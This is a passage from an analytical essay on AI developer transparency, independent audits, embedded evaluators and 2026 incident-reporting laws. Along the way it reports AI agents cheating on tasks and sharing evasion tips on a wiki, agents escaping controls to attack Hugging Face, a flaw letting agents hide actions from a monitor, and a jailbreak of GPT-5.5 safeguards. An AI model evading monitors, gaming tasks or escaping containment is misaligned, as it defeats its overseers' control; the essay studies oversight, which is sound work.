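In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), an article on the accountability of algorithms, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a different objection, that people can see inside a system without understanding it or being able to govern it. For example, anyone can download DeepSeek's open weights and inspect every number, but nobody can work out from them how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Stanford HAI adds that open weights do not guarantee transparency about how a company assessed a model's risks or how people use it.

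Ananny and Crawford also stressed that an algorithm is part of a larger system of people and institutions. The Hugging Face attack involved a model, a benchmark with impossible tasks, safeguards that OpenAI had switched off, and controls that failed to keep the agents offline. An expert who examined only the model would have missed most of this.

A company can disclose more than people can read, whether or not it intends to. METR's investigators had more transcripts from the attack than they could read, and the transparency researchers had a similar problem with public documents. Their AI agent found relevant information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and they found information the agent had missed on an average of eight. Most customers and journalists would probably miss more than these specialists, who spent weeks searching.

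Even people who understand a disclosure may be unable to do anything about it. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its critics could read the new policy and explain what was wrong with it, but they could not make Anthropic keep the old one.

### The California report's four conditions

Bommasani and colleagues offer a reply to these objections in the California report on frontier AI policy, where they argue that information must be available, shareable, legible and verifiable. (Rishi Bommasani is also one of the leaders of the transparency index.) Each condition rules out a kind of openness that would be of little use.

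Information is available only if somebody has collected it. The Future of Life Institute reports that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm, on the models the institute examined.

The company must also be able to share the information with someone. Google told the transparency researchers that exact figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. It could still show the figures to an evaluator in confidence.

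Information is legible when its audience can understand and use it. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs a short account of the relevant tests and their limits. An evaluator may need the raw transcripts and the time and software to analyse them.

Most companies publish too little for outsiders to check their test results. According to Wan and colleagues, only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests of a model's abilities. Only IBM did so for tests of risks, and no company did so for tests of the safeguards built into its model.

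These conditions largely answer O'Neill's objection, because a company takes a bigger risk by deceiving people who can check what it says. They would not stop a company from publishing only the tests its model passed, unless outsiders could verify that the list of tests was complete. Legibility answers part of Ananny and Crawford's objection, but none of the four conditions gives anyone the power to act on what they learn. That power would require auditors whose findings a company cannot ignore, or a regulator with legal powers.

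### Necessary, sufficient or indicative

Openness alone does not make a company trustworthy. A company can publish alarming test results and release the model anyway, or honestly describe a weak safety procedure. Anthropic was the most open of the eight companies in both indexes, but its models still broke into other organisations' systems.

A company can work carefully without publishing information about its work. The Future of Life Institute could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it, but some of them may protect the weights well. Even so, outsiders cannot reasonably trust a company's security if nobody independent has seen evidence of it. Reasonable trust therefore requires openness to at least one competent outsider, though not always to the public. A company that misleads a legislator or an evaluator is less trustworthy for that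 reason alone, even if its engineers do excellent work.

How well openness indicates trustworthiness depends on what the company discloses. A figure for water use is valuable to people who study the environment, but it gives no reason to think that the company monitors its AI agents well. The complete results of tests fixed in advance are much better evidence of trustworthiness, as is a company's report of a serious failure that nobody else had found.

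Small differences in total scores mean much less. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the transparency index was 11 points, only slightly more than companies gained on average by responding to their draft scores.

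## Outside access and audits

People who read a company's disclosures are mostly taking its word for what it does. In April 2019 a group of researchers held a workshop on how AI developers could make statements that others can check. The workshop led to the report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose lead author, Miles Brundage, was then at OpenAI. Many AI companies had published ethics principles by then, but these were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a developer was following them.

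### What makes a claim checkable

In the 2020 report, a verifiable claim must be falsifiable and open to evidence for or against it. This standard is looser than formal verification in computer science, which means proving mathematically that a system has some property. An auditor who reads a sample of a company's records has proved nothing in that sense, but may have good reason to believe the company.

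*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* sorts ways to support such claims into three groups. Institutional mechanisms affect people's incentives and make their behaviour easier to see. They include third-party audits, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), rewards for reporting flaws, and sharing information about incidents. Software mechanisms give evidence about a particular system, such as audit trails, which record how developers built and used it, and interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Hardware mechanisms include secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project used, and public funding for computing power so that academics can test companies' claims themselves.

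An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose a developer says, "We monitor our AI agents closely." It is hard to imagine what would prove this false. The developer could say instead, "From January to June, our automated monitor checked every agent run in training and testing, and a member of staff reviewed every alert within 24 hours." An audit trail would record the runs, alerts and reviews, and an outside auditor could pick 300 runs at random and check them. If the monitor had skipped 1% of runs, the chance that none of the skipped runs would appear in the sample is

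0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A clean sample of 300 runs is therefore good evidence that the monitor skipped fewer than 1% of runs. It is very weak evidence about much rarer gaps, because a sample that size would miss a gap affecting one run in 10,000 about 97% of the time.

The developer could also leave runs out of the audit trail. Measuring how much work its chips did would help reveal this, because if they did far more than the recorded runs explain, some runs are probably missing. Even then, the auditor would know only that the monitor was running, not whether it catches bad behaviour. The developer could provide evidence that it does by letting outsiders plant violations and publishing the share that the monitor caught.

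The 2020 report acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Six years later Brundage led a much larger group that worked out what the audits should look like. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts verify developers' claims about safety and security, and also judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. They think publication alone cannot do this, because many of the details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. (The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could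 expect more work if companies adopted the idea.)

The auditors would look at the whole company, because harm can come from models it never releases. Depending on the purpose of the audit, they could interview staff and examine a model's internals, how it was trained, how the company divides its computing power, and records of who decided what. Their work would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to chatbots.

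Audits of the same company can differ greatly in how much the auditors take on trust, so the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL). At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. AAL-4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, whereas METR had to accept OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were complete when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

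To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If some material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system might summarize or analyze it for the auditors. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

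The proposal has several measures to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient firm. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw a firm's accreditation. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit American listed companies. The proposal is less definite about how auditors should be paid, and calls for urgent work on methods that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. This suggests that nobody has a satisfactory method yet.

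An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes its model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change.

### The test of GPT-5.5

Until 2026, third-party evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release and from outside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave METR remote access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version with fewer restrictions, and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its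 post about the results.

Outside access may leave important safety questions unanswered, as the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5 was the most capable model it had tested on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI nevertheless offered it to the general public and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from unvetted users. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts found a general way around those safeguards after six hours of work. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that other testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious case they had verified. However, AISI could not run the tests it needed to check that version.

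AISI's work was still useful because it uncovered a serious flaw before the public could use the model. But the public had only OpenAI's word that the flaw had been fixed in the released version. Transformer points out that the repaired safeguards may well be strong and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts. The objection is that AISI could have tested the repaired safeguards but didn't get a proper chance to. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on what AISI found.

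To avoid this, a developer would have to give the evaluator the exact version it plans to release, allow enough time for a second test, and wait for the evaluator to finish before releasing it. Repeating the first six hours of work would not have been enough, because the flaws that were easiest to find would presumably have been gone by then.

### The promise of employee-like access

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed deeper access in September 2026, when he pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company to study its models and practices. Scripps News reported that Anthropic planned to give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

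Some of the details came from GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, which recommended starting with three subjects: how a company monitors the agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions it applies to them, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommended that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that these included giving the company time to fix problems before evaluators made them public. Such a delay is common practice for security flaws, but an open-ended one would let a company postpone bad news.

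OpenAI had already tried a version of this over the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at the company to examine its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but that OpenAI had them accompanied and let them use only its devices. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Outsiders testing a finished model would probably have missed it. OpenAI later said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, so the public again had to rely on OpenAI's account.

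### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. The table draws on the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

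| Evaluator | What it will study | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring records, approved staff | Six people for four months; only agreed models, periods and questions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
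| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) | Intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | One training run; a broader study of monitoring still awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected released and unreleased models, the tests and results, safety documents, some researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |

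Apollo's assignment is the closest to the rewritten claim about monitoring. Apollo will test four statements, each of which could turn out to be false: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke models to subvert them, that models have not tried to do so during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Within its one training run, METR has more freedom to set its own priorities and change its approach as it learns more. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will work on site and examine how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

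The evaluators cannot publish everything they see. Apollo plans two reports setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect what they can conclude. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

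These terms are an improvement on the summer pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the pilot, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the two organizations were not free to disclose the cuts. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

According to thezvi, Transluce cannot publicly share its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on models of this kind. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but helping OpenAI improve its training is closer to consulting than to auditing.

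CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that it was still unclear who should pay evaluators, and quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that they need a viable business model. Under the policy OpenAI announced in November 2025, according to a summary by Stan Ventures, it compensates assessors with money or computing power, regardless of the result. In the new agreements, OpenAI will supply Apollo and Transluce with the tools and computing power for their tests. A fee that does not depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator may still want the company to invite it back. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols that also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, two of the safeguards in the auditing proposal.

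### Who decides what the evaluators examine

Several AI safety researchers complained that this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who helped uncover the DseWiki episode, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved, but if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

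OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. AI companies fear that evaluators could take valuable methods to a rival, and access to Slack would expose much that has nothing to do with safety. But an evaluator might also learn from internal messages when officials first heard about an incident such as DseWiki.

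Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what it covers. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.) OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluators' teams, and it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The criticism is somewhat too sweeping, because Apollo and METR reach their own conclusions and OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing. But even an honest audit can be uninformative if the company being audited controls its scope.

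Some illustrative numbers show by how much. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem. An evaluator will find the problem 90% of the time if it lies within the scope of the audit, never finds one outside it, and raises no false alarms. Let s be the chance that the problem, if it exists, lies within the scope. After a clean report, the observer should think

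P(problem | clean report) = 0.3(1 − 0.9s) / [0.3(1 − 0.9s) + 0.7].

The evaluator is equally skilled and honest in the following three cases, and only s differs. If the audit covers everything, s is 100% and the estimate falls from 30% to 4%. If the audit covers half of the places where the problem might be, the estimate falls to 19%. If the company steers the evaluator away from its weak points so that s is only 10%, the estimate falls to 28%, and the observer learns almost nothing from the report.

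Most of the November subjects concern how models behave. None of the four assignments seems to focus on permissions and security controls, GovAI's second priority, even though those controls failed to keep OpenAI's agents off the internet in July. The chosen subjects are still important, since a model that secretly worked against its developers would be a grave danger, and nothing shows that OpenAI chose them to hide something. Mowshowitz also notes that no evaluator will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He thinks people should be glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, while recognising that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

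The agreements have some features of an AAL-2 audit, particularly access to training records and unreleased models. But they don't examine the company as a whole, as an AAL-2 audit does, and the engagements are much shorter than the continuous work GovAI recommended. METR wrote in October that evaluators studying unreleased models should ideally see as much code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's study would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

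### Cotra's case for evidence first

Even with better access, an auditor needs a claim precise enough to check. Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too general to confirm or refute cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Some companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. The risk may also change quickly if AI systems start to improve themselves, so a sound judgement might not hold a few months later.

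She says outside checks on compliance with safety policies are valuable, but she worries that people are talking about verification before there is much to verify. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses about a danger, look for many kinds of evidence for and against them, and publish as much of that evidence as they can. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack was closer to this than to an audit, because its purpose was to explain the agents' behaviour, not to confirm a claim by OpenAI.

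Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence as well as the conclusions. First, companies need to know what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves. Legal and social obstacles make it hard to exchange this information privately, so companies learn mainly from one another's publications, which usually leave out the practical details. Second, scientists outside the companies cannot contribute much to safety standards while they know so much less than the people inside. They would bring different ideas and, because they gain less from rapid progress, would probably weigh safety against speed differently. Third, readers could judge how well the evaluators did their work.

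She admits that evaluators will still have to redact some material to protect intellectual property, and that they lack the time to document everything. METR's Hugging Face report had an appendix on its methods but left out METR's code and the prompts it gave to the AI agents that helped with the analysis. Readers also have to trust that investigators are not lying about what they saw. A company can also influence a report in less visible ways. METR (2026) recorded that OpenAI's feedback on that report went beyond redactions, and that METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. The disclosure helps, but readers cannot compare the published text with the earlier draft.

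### Where Cotra and the auditing proposal differ

The two positions are closer than the contrast between evidence and verification suggests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do more than check a company's claims. They would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected, and they want reports to explain their reasoning. Cotra accepts confidential access and some redaction. Both want outsiders to see far more than companies now publish, and both worry about evaluators who are too friendly.

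The auditing proposal and Cotra's view differ mainly on what should make the public believe the result. Under the auditing proposal, experts examine confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on because an accreditation body has checked that the experts are competent and independent. Cotra wants other scientists to be able to look at the evidence and reach a different conclusion. Accreditation works reasonably well in accounting, where the profession largely agrees on how to do an audit. An accreditation body for loss-of-control audits would have to decide which methods are good before the field has agreed, and it might endorse a poor one.

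This objection is much weaker for the other risks that auditors would cover. Security specialists already know a lot about checking whether a company controls access to its model weights, and publishing the detailed evidence could help a thief. A confidential expert inspection followed by a short public verdict is probably the best arrangement there. For loss of control, experts disagree about what the evidence means, so outsiders have more reason to ask to see it. Brundage and colleagues' proposal is partly consistent with this, since it calls for research and trials before anyone attempts the higher levels of assurance.

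Scientists will be able to challenge Apollo's conclusions about subversion if OpenAI redacts only details that a competitor could copy. But the agreement may allow OpenAI to remove most of the supporting evidence. Scientists would then have to rely on Apollo's judgement much as they would on an accredited auditor's, even though no accreditation body vouches for Apollo.

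## Laws and employees as sources of disclosure

A company that volunteers for an outside audit can decline the next one, but governments can require disclosure, and employees can reveal what their employer would rather keep private. The European Union and three American states now have laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, and two of the states also protect some employees who speak up.

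### Four disclosure laws

California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

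The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including a failure to follow its own framework. This gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But a developer could still drop a pledge like Anthropic's promise to pause if it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of an incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident,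 which gives a company more room to delay deciding whether an event counts.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit begin a year later.

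The EU's AI Act carries the heaviest fines. Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. Charnock and colleagues trace these deadlines to the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

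| Law | Status in mid-November 2026 | Who receives incident reports | Usual deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duty in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
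| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The public will see little of what developers report to the states, because all three exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

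### Whether SB 53 covered the German wiki

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He was talking about the DseWiki episode, in which OpenAI's agents used a German website to share ways of cheating on their tasks.

The text of SB 53 mostly supports him. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Nobody has suggested that the wiki episode involved any of these. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

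That description fits the wiki better, because the agents discussed how to get around OpenAI's restrictions and disguise what they were doing. SB 53's exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably would not have applied, since nothing suggests that OpenAI set the agents' tasks for that purpose. However, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

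OpenAI could argue that cheating tips on a dormant wiki fall far below this threshold. The state could answer that the law lists evading a developer's control as one of the ways a model might cause a catastrophe, and that agents that coordinate in secret make this more likely. OpenAI would have had the better argument in June, but its position weakened in July, when other agents that had coordinated in a similar way attacked Hugging Face. Johnston is therefore probably right about the wiki, though the text of the law leaves more room for doubt than he suggests.

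He also wanted the law to make sure the public hears about the next incident. SB 53 would not have done this even if it had covered the wiki, because OpenAI would have sent a confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public might eventually have seen one more incident in an anonymised total.

New York's legislators originally passed a broader definition. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records that it included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and a critical failure of a company's controls, if either gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The wiki episode would have fitted this definition more easily, because it did not require the agents to have deceived anyone, though lawyers could still have argued about the risk of critical harm. The final version of the act replaced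 this definition with California's.

The narrower definition has some merit. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, and some of those cases may have been trivial. If developers had to report every such case within 72 hours, officials might overlook the serious ones. Legislators could avoid this by requiring quick reports of serious incidents and a quarterly count of the rest.

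It is harder to say whether EU law covered the wiki. The AI Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the wiki, but a cautious company might do so even if it doubted the law required it.

### Models used only inside a company

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a model when the developer "deploys" it, which means making it available to a third party. The developer does not have to report on a model that never leaves the company. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of such a model.

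Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York has a similar rule, but its office must agree to the schedule. These summaries are confidential, and neither law specifies what they must contain. A developer's public framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages the risks of internal use, but the framework need not describe any particular model.

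Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that developers should answer about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would cover any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. They would give priority to four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
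- How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

They suggest a general public report, with sensitive details going to regulators or trusted outsiders. Developers would update it every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly.

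A company could comply with SB 53 by sending the state a short summary that judged the risk to be low, but answering the four questions would require it to say which safeguards it used. Those answers could have helped before July 2026, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

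Anthropic did this too. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and classifiers used on its public versions when the models hacked three companies. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may therefore not represent how they have used the model. A customer who reads a safety report on a released model may learn little about the risks the model posed inside the company a month earlier.

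Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the reports would leave a written record that could later embarrass them. This seems optimistic, because the record will embarrass a company only if somebody discovers that it is misleading. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check, though in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR assess the risks of their most capable internal models.

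The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require audits from 2028. Auditors will be entitled to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company being audited publishes, but the company can make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditors' report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary. The company chooses and pays the auditors, but payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

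These rules make it harder for a company to steer auditors away from its weak points than it would be under a voluntary agreement. However, the audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, public reports and internal use, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would examine that duty only indirectly, by checking whether the company followed its own framework for handling incidents.

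### What compulsion does to the test

When a company must disclose something or pay a fine, its compliance is weak evidence of its character. Nearly every company, careful or careless, will file a required report, so filing one is about as uninformative as professing good intentions. But outsiders can then judge the company by what the report contains. Refusing to disclose also becomes more serious, because it breaks the law.

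The DseWiki episode may show that companies reveal more when they have a duty to disclose. OpenAI did not tell members of Congress about the wiki when they asked about similar incidents, but it sent a report to the European Commission. Nolan writes that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. However, the Commission has not said whether the report arrived before journalists revealed the episode.

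Even though California requires developers to report incidents, a developer that files no reports may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, decided that they did not meet the definition, or broken the law. None of the three state laws requires a developer to certify that it had no incidents. Certifying this would take a careful company little effort, and a company that knowingly did so falsely would risk a penalty for the false statement as well as for failing to report.

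Once the law sets a minimum, doing more than it requires is better evidence of good faith than complying with it. OpenAI's September 2026 framework for reporting misalignment covers cases that SB 53 mostly does not, and the company publishes the reports. This deserves some credit, but less than if OpenAI had done it before the wiki became news. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that American legislators were also debating whether to require independent security audits, so OpenAI had an interest in showing that voluntary disclosure could work.

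Companies could also publish redacted versions of the reports they now send to states in confidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest this for the quarterly summaries on internal use, because the company will already have written them. A developer would therefore find it difficult to justify refusing by citing the cost.

### Cost, box-ticking and defensive reporting

Reporting takes staff time that a company could spend on making its models safer. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a developer lists its internal models and sets up a procedure, but they did not estimate how much work this would be. The revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heaviest duties. For large ones, following several laws with different deadlines may be the greater burden. All three states would accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting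 if one existed that met their conditions.

Companies may also treat disclosure as a formality. SB 53 requires a report with each new model that includes the company's website, the release date and the languages the model supports, all of which a company could copy from its advertising. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, but the law sets no minimum level of detail. Charnock and colleagues worry that companies might treat any list of disclosures, including the one in their paper, as the most they need to do.

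Defensive reporting is probably the most serious of these problems. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That rule is sensible, but a lawyer may conclude that vague statements are safest. A company might also report so many minor events that officials cannot find the important ones. Questions that require a number, such as the proportion of training changes reviewed by an expert, leave less room for vagueness.

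The laws handle redactions better. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. These rules require what a company withholding information in good faith would normally do anyway.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

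These laws rely heavily on companies to report their own failures. If a company hides an incident, the authorities may hear of it only from an employee.

A large company has many potential witnesses. Suppose that 200 employees know about a serious problem and each has a 1% chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

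If legal threats reduce each employee's chance of speaking out to 0.1%, the chance that anyone does falls to about 18%. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a company can keep a widely known problem secret without completely silencing every employee.

In May 2024, Vox reported on the OpenAI exit papers that Revanur later criticised, which imposed a secret, lifelong ban on criticism. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, shares they had already earned. At a fast-growing start-up, such shares can be worth far more than an employee's salary.

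Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company was removing it from its exit papers. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and departing staff had no way of knowing that OpenAI would not take back their equity.

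On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets, but argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated.

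An agreement like OpenAI's is stronger evidence against a company than a decision not to publish something. A company may withhold a test result because it contains dangerous information or would help a competitor. An ordinary confidentiality agreement already protects such information. A ban on criticism also stops former employees from giving an unfavourable opinion based entirely on public facts, while still letting them praise the company.

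Outsiders can still ask someone else about a document that a company withholds, but silencing employees removes one of the few independent ways to check what the company says. Because OpenAI's former staff could not mention the ban, outsiders might have taken their silence to mean they had no serious complaints.

The agreement did not prove that OpenAI had a dangerous secret. American companies commonly include non-disparagement clauses when they pay people to leave, and lawyers may add them out of habit. But habit does not easily explain why OpenAI's agreement lasted for life, was secret, and put at risk shares that people had already earned. A company also has a legitimate interest in protecting itself from false accusations by mistaken or resentful former employees, though defamation law already deals with many of these accusations.

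### Whistleblower protection and its gaps

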